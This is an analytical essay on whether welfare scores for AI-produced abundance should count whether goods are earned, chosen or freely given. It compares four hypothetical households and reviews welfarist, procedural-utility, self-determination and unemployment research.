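# Should welfare scores for AI outcomes count whether goods are earned, chosen or volunteered?

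## What is being scored, and what most scores leave out

A welfare metric is a rule that turns facts about people's lives into a number used to compare outcomes. Economists use such metrics to judge taxes and benefits, statistical offices publish some every year, and anyone who builds an AI system to make people better off needs one, at least implicitly, to tell whether the system has succeeded. Most welfare metrics depend only on what people end up with, not on how they came to have it. That omission mattered less while wages paid for most of what households bought than it does in an economy where AI systems produce the goods and somebody hands them out.

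Four hypothetical households have the same goods and services over a year, including rent, food, childcare and dental work, worth 40,000 at market prices. The earning household works 1,600 hours at 25 an hour and spends the 40,000 it earns. The cash household has no job, but a public fund pays it 40,000 and it buys the same things in the same shops. The delivery household gets no money. An AI system that it did not appoint works out what it needs and supplies exactly what the household would have bought. The neighbours' household earns 34,000 and buys most of the bundle, while volunteers on its street supply the remaining 6,000 worth in childcare, repairs and cooked meals.

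The source of a good is how a person came to have it, whether by earning it, choosing it, receiving it as a gift or being assigned it. Direct provision means supplying goods, services or cash to people who have not earned, picked or produced them, so it covers both the cash household and the delivery household. An outcome-only score is a welfare metric that gives the same number whenever people end up with the same things, so it has to rate all four households equal. Such a score uses only what the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls the culmination outcome, which is the end result described without the process that led to it. The comprehensive outcome, also Sen's term, is the end result together with that process, including who did the choosing. The four households have the same culmination outcome but four different comprehensive outcomes, and Sen argues that evaluation often needs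 the comprehensive outcome.

Here, "the same things" means the same goods and services. The households may well differ in free time, company, skill and standing among their neighbours. Someone who adds these to the list of what people end up with can tell the households apart without mentioning source. Much of the disagreement is about whether a long enough list of results captures everything that matters about source.

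### Where the comparison comes up

The leaders of the large AI companies have made the question practical. Elon Musk said at the White House on 29 September 2026 that AI and robots would most likely bring an "age of abundance", with a universal high income instead of a basic one (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved from cash towards shared ownership. By May 2026 he no longer thought fixed payments alone would be enough (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). In July, Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a 5% transfer of equity from the leading AI companies to US sovereign funds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that if AI permanently drives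 down the demand for labour, a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term income support.

None of this money would be pay for work. Musk's version would presumably put most people in the position of the cash household. Altman's is harder to place, because a dividend on a stake that every citizen holds is neither a wage nor quite a handout. OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would send returns directly to people whether or not they have any investments (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*). Amodei does not regard the money as a full replacement for the job. His essay calls meaning, purpose and agency "ultimately more important" than economic provision, and adds that policy cannot directly address them. Anthropic's companion statement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, includes the sentence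 "There is dignity in work." If that is wrong, a metric is correct to score the earning household and the cash household equally, but if it is right, the metric leaves out something that the people proposing the cash care about.

The tie would matter soonest in appraisals of policy. For a world of roughly 5% unemployment, Anthropic recommends measures that keep people earning, including training grants, incentives for firms to retain staff, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job. For unprecedented unemployment, it turns to basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing. Suppose an official can keep a household at its 40,000 bundle either by subsidising its job or by paying it cash, and the subsidy costs the public 2,000 more. Cash wins on an outcome-only score, and would still win if the subsidy cost only one unit more. Amodei thinks society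 should readily accept the costs and inefficiencies of pro-employment policies, partly because they give it time to adapt. An appraiser could count that time as a further outcome, but an outcome-only score sets the value of earning itself at zero before anyone looks at the evidence.

*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, describes models in which thousands or even millions of AI agents stand in for people, so that researchers can run the equivalent of randomised policy trials in software. A real household can report that it is miserable, but a household in a simulated AI future has whatever welfare the modeller's formula assigns to it. If that formula counts only consumption, no run of the model can show a loss from people no longer earning what they consume. The modeller could ask a language-model agent how satisfied it is with life,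 but the reply would be at best a prediction of what a person would say, and somebody would have to check it against real people's answers.

The same agenda covers how economists might adapt social welfare functions, the formulas that combine individual welfare into one social total, to align AI systems. Used this way, the metric shapes what a system does, because training pushes the system towards whatever raises its score. If developers reward a household assistant for how closely the contents of the cupboards match what the family wants, and the assistant buys more reliably than the family does, then training favours taking over the shopping. Leaving choice out of the objective is enough to cause this, even if nobody decided that choosing is worthless.

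Tests of AI products can have the same gap on a smaller scale. A tester might record what people put in their baskets when they shop for themselves, have an AI agent fill a basket for each of them, and score the overlap. A perfect overlap gets full marks, and it puts the shopper in the same position as the delivery household. To distinguish a basket someone filled themselves from an identical one the agent filled, the tester would need to record separately who picked the goods.

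### Four families of metric

Metrics built on consumption or income are the most common. At market prices, the bundle is worth 40,000 in all four homes, since a loaf costs the same whether it is bought with wages or a grant. Actual statistics do separate the households, but for reasons that have little to do with whether the source of goods matters. If only wages count, the figures are 40,000 for the earning household, zero for the cash and delivery households, and 34,000 for the neighbours' household. If cash from any source counts, the cash household rises to 40,000, while the delivery household still appears destitute despite its full larder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that goods with a zero price often have zero weight in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard total of what an economy produces, and that AI may push the cost of supplying one more unit of many goods close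 to zero. They suggest large online choice experiments, which can estimate what people would need in return for giving up a free good. In the example, this better measurement would make the households look more alike, because counting the volunteers' 6,000 and the delivered goods would return everyone to 40,000.

The households' scores differ again when economists add the value of free time to consumption, as some do. At 10 an hour, the cash household's 1,600 hours without work are worth 16,000, which takes its score to 56,000. The neighbours' household works 1,360 hours, 240 fewer than the earning household, and scores 42,400. The earning household stays at 40,000 and comes last, which may surprise anyone who believes in the dignity of work. It comes last because this method counts work only as free time given up for money and leaves out anything else a person might get from working.

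The second family of scores is self-reported wellbeing. Survey researchers ask about life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their life, often on a scale from 0 to 10, or about affect, how a person feels from hour to hour. These measures can separate all four households because the answers may reflect anything that affects people, such as boredom, pride or the pleasure of a neighbour's visit, but only as far as people feel it. If the delivery household is entirely content, its score won't show a loss, and someone who thinks it has lost something important will have to identify that loss some other way. The scores also don't show why households differ. A gap of half a point between the earning household and the delivery household could reflect the job, the shopping or the colleagues.

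A more practical weakness is that there is usually nobody to survey about a policy that does not exist yet. The analyst then has to forecast wellbeing, typically by applying the relationship between income and life satisfaction in existing surveys to the new incomes. If income is the only input, the cash household ties with the earning household after all. The forecast may even overstate the cash household's wellbeing. If most of the income in the original surveys came from jobs, the estimate can attribute the benefits of work to money, and so predict those benefits for people who have no work.

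On the preference-satisfaction view, a life goes better the more it goes the way the person wants. Whether the four households score differently depends on what their preferences are about. Textbook consumer theory defines preferences over bundles of goods, so households with identical bundles tie. If preferences cover whole situations, including how the goods were obtained, the result can change. For example, the members of the delivery household might accept as little as 37,000 worth of goods they had picked themselves in place of the 40,000 that arrives. Picking would then be worth 3,000 to them, and their delivered bundle would count as 37,000. Shopping data can't reveal that figure, because receipts record choices among goods and the household never had the option of trading goods for the right to shop. A choice experiment that offered this trade could reveal it.

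A preference can also go unmet without changing how someone feels. Suppose a household wants its neighbours to help it willingly, but the council is secretly paying them. The household feels no different and reports the same life satisfaction, yet it is not getting what it wanted. It would score lower on a preference metric that took the secret payments into account.

The fourth family, capability indices, comes from Sen's work. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well fed or taking part in the life of a town, and a capability is the real freedom to achieve it. An index of real freedoms ranks the delivery household below the cash household, which could have bought a cheaper flat and a better bicycle, even though the delivery household would have bought the same things anyway. The earning and cash households are harder to compare, because their ranking depends largely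 on whether the cash household could get a job if it wanted one. For the neighbours' household, 6,000 of the bundle lasts only as long as the neighbours' goodwill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise a related worry about whole economies, that a highly centralised system might optimise more decisions while eroding individual autonomy and liberty. A capability index could record both effects.

Published indices seldom count the options that people had but didn't take, because these are hard to observe. Statisticians mostly record achievements instead and treat them as a guide to freedom. The United Nations' Human Development Index, the best-known descendant of the capability approach, combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. Four equally healthy and equally educated households would tie on these measures if the bundle were counted as income.

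### Earned, chosen, freely given

The complaint that being given something is not the same as getting it for oneself conflates several questions: whether the good was earned, whether it was chosen, and whether a person gave it freely. The answers differ among the four households.

| Household | Earned? | Chosen? | Given freely by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cash | No | Yes | No |
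| Delivery | No | No | No |
| Neighbours' | 34,000 of it | Mostly | 6,000 of it |

The answers to these questions can vary independently. A worker whose employer pays in vouchers for the company shop has earned the goods but had little say over them. A couple with a wedding list choose their presents but earn none of them. A casserole left on the doorstep after a funeral is neither earned nor chosen, and that doesn't make it worse. Comparing a family living on wages with a family living on whatever an AI system sends is therefore a poor test, because earning and choosing both change at once. If the first family is better off, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Of these questions, the earning and cash households differ only on earning. The cash and delivery households differ on choosing. To isolate the effect of giving, one would compare the neighbours' household with a copy in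 which an AI system supplies the same 6,000 of childcare, repairs and meals.

Each question has unclear cases. "Chosen" may refer to the goods or to the arrangement. A family that hires an AI system to do its shopping, and can dismiss it, has chosen something important even if it never picks a vegetable, whereas the delivery household had no say in either. "Earned" fits wages well and dividends from a public fund badly, and people will disagree about whether it fits years of unpaid care for a parent. "Freely" excludes the neighbour who helps because people would gossip otherwise. The question about giving also brings in people whom a score for the recipients leaves out. The neighbours spend evenings working on someone else's gutters, and whatever they gain or lose by it belongs in their own households' scores.

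## The case for counting only results

The best-developed defence of scoring the four households equally starts from welfarism, the view that only people's wellbeing counts in judging how good a situation is. This defence doesn't require believing that goods are all that matters. Bramble's encyclopedia entry *Welfarism* gives two main reasons for the view's appeal. Many people feel that nothing could be good or bad in a universe without sentient beings. And most things that seem obviously good, such as health or the end of a conflict, seem good chiefly because they improve lives. By the same reasoning, a welfarist would find it hard to see what is good about earning the rent if earning it makes nobody's life better than receiving it would.

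In *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society* (2023), Layard and De Neve would judge a society by how happy its members are, "irrespective of how they became so". They add a practical reason in *The Case for Wellbeing* (2023). An official with several goals needs weights to trade them off, and they argue that only a single overall objective can supply those weights. Suppose the official awards points for both consumption and earning, and so has to decide how many points a job is worth. If the answer depends on how much jobs improve people's lives, the official could score that improvement directly.

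### The absorption argument

More generally, a good measure of wellbeing already includes any improvement that earning or choosing makes to a life, so there is nothing further to add. This absorption argument needs a broad notion of wellbeing, and the Harvard law and economics scholars Kaplow and Shavell (2003) use a very broad one in *Fairness Versus Welfare*. They include goods and services, aesthetic fulfilment, feelings for others and anything else that people value, even a taste for fairness, at whatever weight people actually place on it. So a family's pride in paying its own way goes into the score, along with its dislike of the boss. Kaplow and Shavell reject giving earning any weight beyond what it is worth to the family.

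Supporters of counting only results argue that giving extra weight to earned goods can make everyone worse off. Suppose a town council can offer its residents, who are all alike, either jobs that pay 40,000 or grants of 40,000. With everything included, even pride and boredom, each resident's wellbeing would be 7.0 out of 10 with the jobs and 7.1 with the grants. If the council uses a metric that adds 0.2 for earning, the jobs score 7.2 and the council chooses them, although every resident would be better off with the grants.

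Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, restate a general theorem that doesn't require people to be identical. Roughly, suppose a metric rates situation X above situation Y because people in X earned their goods, even though everyone has the same wellbeing in both. If a little of something everybody likes is then added to Y, everyone is better off in Y. But if the metric is continuous, meaning that small changes in goods produce only small changes in the score, a small enough addition will leave X ahead. The metric therefore violates the Pareto principle, which requires a policy to rank higher if everyone is strictly better off under it. Kaplow and Shavell count rewards for merit among the ideas that fail this test, along with the use of capabilities instead of utilities, so the argument would also rule out capability indices.

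Richard Craswell, commenting on Kaplow and Shavell's work, suggested giving fairness its extra weight except where this would make everyone worse off. They reply that such a rule can rank plans in a circle. To adapt their example to the town, suppose that everyone earns a living under plan A, five residents live on grants under plan B, and fifteen do under plan C. Moving from A to B, or from B to C, helps some residents and hurts others, so the exception doesn't apply, and the weight on earning places A above B and B above C. But if everyone is slightly better off under C than under A, the exception applies and C ranks above A.

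It is less clear how much this should worry someone who wants to give credit for earning. Kaplow and Shavell accept that real policies rarely if ever make everyone better off, and they use the theorem to test principles. The size of the credit also limits the damage. In the town, a credit of 0.2 can never outweigh a loss of more than 0.2 per resident. Someone who thinks earning matters in itself may accept losses of that size, and the theorem shows only that some loss is possible. The theorem also takes people's preferences as given. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang pointed out that comparisons between societies with different preferences need further assumptions, though Kaplow and Shavell find those assumptions compelling. This could matter for AI, since a generation brought up on deliveries might not want to earn at all.

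More basically, the absorption argument supports measuring wellbeing rather than using an outcome-only score. Pride and boredom can't change an index that records 40,000 of consumption for each household, so an analyst can't justify that index on the grounds that wellbeing already includes the benefits of earning. The analyst would need evidence that earning and choosing don't affect wellbeing, or at least that their effects cancel out.

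Whether a wellbeing measure captures the value of earning or choosing a good also depends on what wellbeing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates theories based on pleasure, on the satisfaction of desires, and on an objective list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. If only pleasure counts, earning matters only as far as people enjoy its effects, which leads to Robert Nozick's objection about a machine that supplies perfect experiences. If an objective list includes autonomy, a welfarist could rank the delivery household below the cash household even if both felt exactly the same. A long enough list would almost certainly capture the value of earning and choosing, so the disagreement would be about what belongs on it. Layard and De Neve keep their list short, relying mainly on life satisfaction and affect. They leave out the survey question about whether the things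 people do in life are worthwhile, partly because they see virtue as a means to wellbeing and not a part of it. Earners and recipients might differ most in their answers to that survey question.

The other half of the argument, that there is nothing to add if a life is no better, restates welfarism, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks a hard-working family deserves its comforts in a way that a lucky one does not. Bramble's "impure" welfarism leaves room for desert, though he notes that it then faces the charge of fetishism, because it can rank one outcome above another even when it is better for nobody. Kaplow and Shavell try to explain the intuition away by arguing that notions of fairness appeal to people because they match social norms, which people absorb because the norms are useful in everyday life. On that account, the belief that people should earn their keep made sense while nearly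 everything had to be produced by hand or by people minding machines, and it could easily outlive its usefulness. That is a reason to be suspicious of the intuition, but a useful norm may still track something that matters.

### People who cannot earn

A premium on earned goods also lowers the scores of people who have no prospect of earning. This is hard to reconcile with the principle behind Layard and De Neve's formula for social welfare, that everybody's wellbeing is equally important. Suppose a metric counts received goods at 90% of their market price. A disabled adult who lives on benefits and has the 40,000 bundle then scores 36,000. So does a pensioner, or someone who looks after a parent with dementia and may well work longer hours than the earning household. The discount also applies to nearly everything children consume. If officials use the score to allocate money, 1,000 of disability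 benefit adds only 900 while 1,000 of wage subsidy adds the full 1,000, so they have a reason to direct help away from people who can't work.

A reasonable reply to part of this is that health indices give ill people lower scores without implying that they matter less, and the low score can be a reason to help them. But the reply works only if recipients are missing something, which is doubtful for pensioners. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, cite research in which retirement raises happiness and life satisfaction on average, even though unemployment is usually bad for people.

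The objection is much weaker against a separate credit for opportunity. Suppose the metric counts all goods at full value and adds 4,000 for anyone who has a real opportunity to earn. The earning household scores 44,000, and a disabled adult who can't find an accessible workplace scores 40,000. The gap is still 4,000, as it was with the discount, but the incentives are different. Another 1,000 of disability benefit now adds 1,000 to the score. A pensioner who could get a job but prefers to garden keeps the credit. An employer who installs a lift raises the disabled adult's score by making a job possible. Someone too ill for any job still doesn't get the credit, so part of the problem remains. A credit for opportunities to choose would reach more people, since many who can't earn can still choose their own groceries.

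### Work as toil

For many people, earning is mostly a burden. Layard and De Neve report a 2004 study by Daniel Kahneman's team, in which around 900 Texan women reconstructed the previous day and recorded how they had felt during each activity. The researchers subtracted negative feelings from positive ones, each on a scale from 0 to 6. Working averaged 2.7 and commuting 2.6, the two lowest scores among the fifteen activities listed. Relaxing averaged 3.9 and socialising 4.0. Shopping averaged 3.2, so even an AI system that did only the shopping might free people to do something they enjoy more.

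If these averages carried over, an earning household that spent its 1,600 working hours relaxing instead would gain 1.2 points in each of those hours. One reason to expect a smaller gain is that the women relaxed for about two hours a day, and a sixth hour may be less pleasant than the second. Another is that a job can also improve the evening or a person's view of their life as a whole, and ratings of how people feel while working don't measure either benefit. The women's average score at work, 2.7, was still well above zero, so on average they felt more good than bad.

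The toil argument ranks the cash household above the earning household, as does a metric that puts a price on free time, so it doesn't really support a tie either.

### A model of phasing out work

Korinek and Juelfs build a formal model on this idea. They ask who should work, and who should get what, as machines replace labour. Each person's wellbeing depends on consumption and leisure:

U = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ), where c = wℓ + T

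Here c is consumption, c₀ is the minimum needed to survive, and ℓ is the share of available time spent working. A person who worked all the time would produce w. T is income from other sources, such as machines or a benefit. Each extra unit of consumption or leisure is worth less than the one before. The leisure lost to work lowers welfare, starting with the first hour.

Once T covers survival, the person is better off working only if w is greater than v′(1)/u′(T − c₀), the value of the first bit of leisure given up divided by the value of an extra unit of consumption. For example, if u and v are both logarithms and survival costs 10,000, the threshold is T − 10,000. Someone with 20,000 of other income should then work only if they could produce more than 10,000, while someone with 40,000 should work only if they could produce more than 30,000.

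The model then adds many people with different productivity and a planner who weights their wellbeing equally. The planner gives everyone the same consumption, because an extra unit does the most good for whoever has least, and assigns work to the most productive. Suppose, in the logarithmic example, that each person consumes 40,000 and that total output is the sum of what each person produces. Someone who could produce 60,000 should work half the time, and someone who could produce 25,000 should not work at all. If machines raise everyone's consumption to 70,000, the more productive person should stop working too.

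The less productive stop working first because they value an hour of leisure as much as anyone else does, but society loses less output when they take it. Korinek and Juelfs call this a comparative advantage in enjoying leisure, and contrast it with welfare systems that push people with low productivity into work. Oddly, the least productive end up best off, since they consume as much as everyone else and have more free time. Korinek and Juelfs present this result as an ideal benchmark. A real government couldn't simply assign work this way, since productive people could hide their ability.

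Nobody in this benchmark gets more for having earned it. In the United States, someone at the 90th percentile consumes about four times as much as someone at the 10th. Korinek and Juelfs estimate that, with a commonly used utility function, the planner would have to give the richer person 16 times the weight of the poorer one to justify that gap.

The basic version of the model leaves out everything that work provides besides pay. An extended version adds "work amenities" such as structure, identity and meaning, which grow with hours worked at a rate that differs between people. In this version, the planner phases out work first for people who have both low productivity and little satisfaction from their jobs. Someone whose first hour of work provides amenities worth more than the leisure it takes up should keep working, even if they produce nothing of economic value. For some people, no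 amount of consumption would make up for losing their job.

Korinek and Juelfs think most workers are not like this. They cite a Gallup report that nearly 85% of employees worldwide, and 65% in the United States, are not engaged or are actively disengaged at work, and suggest that such people would accept less than their wages to give up their jobs. Low engagement is weak evidence for that claim, because a bored employee may still value the colleagues or the standing that comes with having a job.

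The model also includes benefits that workers overlook, such as a daily routine, and benefits to other people, such as social connections and political stability. The best subsidy for work equals the sum of the two, converted into money. It can be negative, for instance when commuters clog the roads or someone works long hours in the mistaken belief that it makes them happy. Without such effects, the paper finds no reason to make benefits conditional on work and favors an unconditional basic income. A basic income would also improve the jobs that remain, because people who can afford to refuse bad ones can hold out for better pay and conditions.

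Korinek and Juelfs conjecture that society could, in the long run, supply the benefits of work in other ways, and retirement is their main encouraging example. But they also note that retired people benefit from believing they have earned their rest after decades of work. A 20-year-old on a basic income wouldn't have that benefit. Korinek and Juelfs propose a public narrative in which humanity as a whole has earned its retirement, which might or might not convince someone who has never had a job. In *Transformative AI* (2026), his slides for a Bank of England keynote, Korinek lists the distribution of "meaning & agency" as a concern alongside income and asks whether work should be mandatory.

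The source of income has no effect in the model. Wages and benefits are added together in c, so a unit of either adds the same wellbeing. Amenities depend on hours worked, not on whether the work is paid, so in the model a person on a basic income who did their old job unpaid would get as much meaning from it as before. If some of that meaning comes from being paid, or from doing something other people need, that part would shrink as machines took over, and working for its own sake would be worth less than the model implies.

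## The case that process matters through its effects on people

In Korinek and Juelfs's model, a unit of wages and a unit of benefits are equally good for the person who gets them. That assumption about people could be false. Some economists and psychologists argue that how people get things affects how well their lives go, sometimes as much as the things themselves do. Welfarists can accept this. If earning, choosing or having a say makes people better off, a score that counts only outcomes leaves out part of their wellbeing.

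### Procedural utility

Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, define procedural utility as the wellbeing people gain from living and acting under institutionalised processes, as far as these contribute to a positive sense of self. They take utility to mean wellbeing, which researchers can measure by asking people, and not just the preferences that purchases reveal. Processes affect wellbeing through their outcomes, but also directly, because people care how they see themselves and how others see them. When a manager consults employees, for example, the employees also learn something about their standing.

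Their main example is a study by Lind and colleagues of litigants in American federal courts whose disputes had gone to arbitration. These litigants could accept the award or insist on a trial. The size of the award affected their decision, but whether they thought the procedure had been fair affected it much more, even with up to $800,000 at stake.

One objection is that feeling respected is itself an outcome. Frey and colleagues agree, if "outcome" covers everything people value, but they complain that economists in practice count money and other instrumental results. They compare procedural utility to transaction costs, which were always costs but became much more useful to economists once they had a name.

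Procedural utility also differs from a taste for fair distributions. Someone who only dislikes inequality has no reason to prefer one of the four households to another, since each has 40,000 worth of goods. Frey and colleagues illustrate this with a survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm. Because people generally accept a price rise when the shop's own costs have gone up, Frey and colleagues infer that customers object to how the shop treats them. The example doesn't fully separate the two, because Kahneman and his co-authors explained the answers by what each side is entitled to, including the firm's usual profit, which partly concerns who gets what.

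People who care about process don't always prefer markets. When Frey and Pommerehne asked about a similar shortage, 73% of respondents called a price rise unfair, but only 57% said the same of allocation by the local authorities and 24% of first come, first served. The shortages were imagined, so the answers are weak evidence about everyday shopping, but they give some reason not to assume that people would resent an AI system's deliveries just because no market was involved. Frey and colleagues expect procedures to matter most where people can't easily leave, so how the delivery household is treated would matter more if it had only one supplier.

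### The Swiss test

Procedural utility is hard to measure because a better process often produces better results too. People who can vote directly on public spending may be happier because they value having a say, or because the money is better spent. Frey and Stutzer (2001), in *Beyond Bentham*, tried to separate these explanations by looking at foreigners in Switzerland, who live with the results of the votes but can't take part in them.

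Switzerland's 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a vote. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton from 1 to 6, based on how many signatures a campaign needs, how long it has to collect them and how much new spending it takes to allow a referendum. They combined these scores with more than 6,000 interviews from 1992 to 1994, in which residents rated their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. The average ratings were:

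| | Cantons with weaker rights | Cantons with stronger rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | 0.23 |
| Foreign residents | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

If stronger rights helped only by improving policy, foreigners should have benefited as well. Their average satisfaction was almost the same in both groups of cantons, while citizens were 0.23 points more satisfied where rights were stronger. Subtracting the foreigners' difference from the citizens' difference gives 0.25 points, the raw estimate of procedural utility.

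Frey and Stutzer then adjusted for income, health, age, employment, language region and other characteristics. Each extra point on the index of rights was associated with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the share of citizens who were completely satisfied with life. For foreigners the rise was 2.3 points smaller. If foreigners get the full benefit of better policy and no procedural utility, about two-thirds of the citizens' gain comes from the right to take part. Frey and Stutzer estimate that this procedural gain is 11.6 percentage points larger in Basel-Land, the canton with the strongest rights, than in Geneva, the one with the weakest. (Multiplying 2.3 by the difference in the index gives about 9.) By comparison, moving from the lowest income group to the highest was associated with a rise of 6.5 points.

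Having the right to vote seemed to matter more than using it. Citizens were 0.13 points more satisfied in cantons with high turnout, but so were foreigners, who could not vote, so none of the difference can be attributed to the act of voting. Frey and Stutzer (2005) reach the same conclusion in *Beyond outcomes*, the later published version. But the turnout figures are averages for whole cantons, so the study doesn't compare people who voted with people who didn't. If the finding is right and extends to shopping, the delivery household might gain from being allowed to pick its own groceries even if it never did.

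The main weakness of the design is that it assumes foreigners share fully in the benefits of better policy. Where citizens have more control, they may choose policies that favor themselves, and foreigners would then gain less because the policies serve them less well. Foreigners may also mind their exclusion more where citizens decide more, in which case part of the gap between the two groups is a harm to foreigners rather than a gain to citizens.

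Frey and Stutzer discuss both possibilities and test them using Swiss citizens who also hold another nationality. These people live under the same policies as other citizens, so if favouritism towards citizens explained the result, they should also have gained from stronger rights. Instead, the estimated effect on them was negative. Frey and Stutzer suggest that dual citizens may care less about Swiss procedures or be less integrated. But dual citizens can vote, so unless one accepts that explanation, the negative estimate counts against the theory that the right to vote makes people happier.

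The estimate is also imprecise. The difference between citizens and foreigners is significant only at the 10% level, and it loses that significance when the analysis controls for the share of foreigners in each canton, although its size hardly changes. The study is some evidence that political rights have value beyond the policies they produce, but it doesn't compare income people earn with income they are given.

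### Having a say over pay

*Do Workers Enjoy Procedural Utility?* (Benz and Stutzer, 2003) is more directly about earned income. It uses a 1998 survey of British employees, with a final sample of 22,622 people from 1,774 workplaces. Only about 6% said that managers frequently asked for their views on pay. These employees were more satisfied with their pay than others with similar jobs, hours, qualifications and wages. Frequent consultation raised the probability of being one point more satisfied, on a five-point scale, by 8.4 percentage points. An increase in hourly pay from about £5.20 to £8.60 raised it by 5.5 points.

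Part of this effect probably comes from working somewhere pleasant. When Benz and Stutzer adjusted for how well managers and staff got on, the estimate fell by about a third, and adjusting for consultation on other subjects removed roughly another third. The remaining effect was still statistically significant and hardly changed when they also adjusted for satisfaction with other aspects of the job, which counts against the idea that managers simply consult people who are already contented. They had expected consultation to matter most to people with disappointing pay, but found no sign of that.

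Everyone in this survey was earning, so the study shows that one way of earning can be better than another. Frey and colleagues similarly report that in British, German and Swiss data, self-employed people were more satisfied with their work than employees with similar pay and hours, and employees of large firms were less satisfied than those of small ones. If this reflects a dislike of taking orders, the earning household's score should depend on who it works for.

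### Why the same job can help one person and harm another

Frey and colleagues take much of their explanation from self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to do well. Autonomy is the sense of acting willingly and not under someone else's control. It doesn't mean independence, since a person can willingly follow an instruction when they see the point of it. Competence is the sense of being able to do things effectively, and relatedness is the sense of being connected to other people.

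According to the theory, surroundings that support these needs make people's motivation more autonomous, and both meeting the needs and having more autonomous motivation improve wellbeing. *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 344 samples, describes motives ranging from controlled to autonomous. People with the most controlled motives act because of external incentives such as pay or punishment. Ego involvement, which means acting to protect one's self-esteem, is slightly less controlled. People with more autonomous motives act because they value what the activity achieves or, in the most autonomous case, because it interests them. Some people have no real motive, which psychologists call amotivation.

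The theory therefore predicts that the same activity can help or harm someone depending on why they do it. Suppose two care workers each earn 40,000 for 1,600 hours of the same work. One believes in the work and the other does it only to pay the rent. The theory predicts that the first will be better off. Similarly, a bonus that shows someone they did well can support their sense of competence, but the same bonus can undermine their interest in a task if an employer uses it to pressure them into doing it.

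Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, reviewed 60 meta-analyses of the theory. Most of the results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. By the review's standard, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is large. In 124 samples of workers, job satisfaction correlated at 0.57 with interest in the work itself and at −0.32 with amotivation, or lack of motivation. Among teachers, autonomous motivation correlated at 0.46 with general wellbeing, and controlled motivation correlated at 0.16 with distress. Another meta-analysis, covering about 30,000 people, found that incentives by themselves had little effect on whether people's needs were met.

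Correlations like these can't show that meeting needs makes people happy. Cheerful people may enjoy their jobs more, and anyone who answers two questionnaires in a good mood will make the answers look related. Larger samples don't remove this problem. *Need Support and Need Thwarting* (Howard, Slemp and Wang, 2024) combined 8,693 correlations from 388,912 students, and *Pathways to Student Motivation*, a similar meta-analysis, states that it "cannot speak definitively on the issue of causality". Richard Ryan, the lead author of the 60-study review, helped develop the theory, so the review isn't a neutral assessment.

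Experiments provide better evidence, though the effects are smaller. Across 41 studies, letting people choose some part of a task increased their interest in it, an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.15. In 23 experiments, giving people a reason for a task made them feel more autonomous (0.20) but slightly less competent (−0.10). Ryan and colleagues also cover 74 studies of health programmes, most of them randomised trials, in which participants came to feel more autonomous (0.38) and more competent (0.30). These experiments show that other people can change whether someone's needs are met, but they measured motivation and feelings about an activity more than how well a person's life was going.

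The evidence on rewards is more disputed. Three early meta-analyses found that rewards can reduce people's interest in a task, but in a fourth, Cameron and Pierce found no meaningful effect and concluded that it was time to abandon this part of the theory.

Self-determination theory gives little support to earning as such. A wage is an external incentive, and the motivation of someone who works only for the money is near the controlled end of the range. A job can still meet all three needs by requiring skill, providing colleagues and allowing some freedom in how the work is done. Under the theory, the cash household should do better than the earning household if its members had left jobs they hated for a project they cared about, and worse if they had lost the only thing they were good at.

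### What the unemployed lose

Marie Jahoda based a more specific account of jobs on her study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed during the Great Depression. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* that Jahoda called income the manifest function of employment, the one people mention when asked why they work. She also identified five latent benefits, which jobs provide without anyone intending it: time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and collective purpose, the sense of being useful in something shared. The villagers' sudden free time turned out to be a "tragic gift" because they were used to having others organise their days and couldn't do it themselves.

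Jahoda thought that losing the latent benefits of work explained most of the distress of unemployment. David Fryer replied that the main cause was losing the income. People who are short of money can do less and can't plan for the future, and he thought this loss of control harmed them. If AI takes people's jobs, replacing their lost wages in full should prevent most of the damage on Fryer's account, but much of it would remain on Jahoda's.

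*The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits* (Creed and Macintyre, 2001) compared the two explanations among 248 unemployed people. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing, which favours Fryer. The latent benefits also helped to predict it. Status was the strongest of these, followed by time structure and collective purpose. According to the paper's abstract, all five contributed significantly, but according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review by Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), social contact and activity did not. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't rule out that people who already feel low worry more about money. It also included no employed people, so it can't show why the unemployed are worse off than those with jobs.

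Larger meta-analyses suggest that Jahoda and Fryer were both partly right. Paul and colleagues combined 106 studies and found that employed people reported more of all five latent benefits than unemployed people, and less financial strain. The gap was widest for status, at 0.94 standard deviations, and narrowest for social contact, at 0.39. When they used the six factors together to predict mental health, money had the largest weight (0.20), followed by collective purpose (0.16), time structure (0.15) and status (0.13). Social contact and activity added little. Together, the six factors explained only 19% of the differences in mental health.

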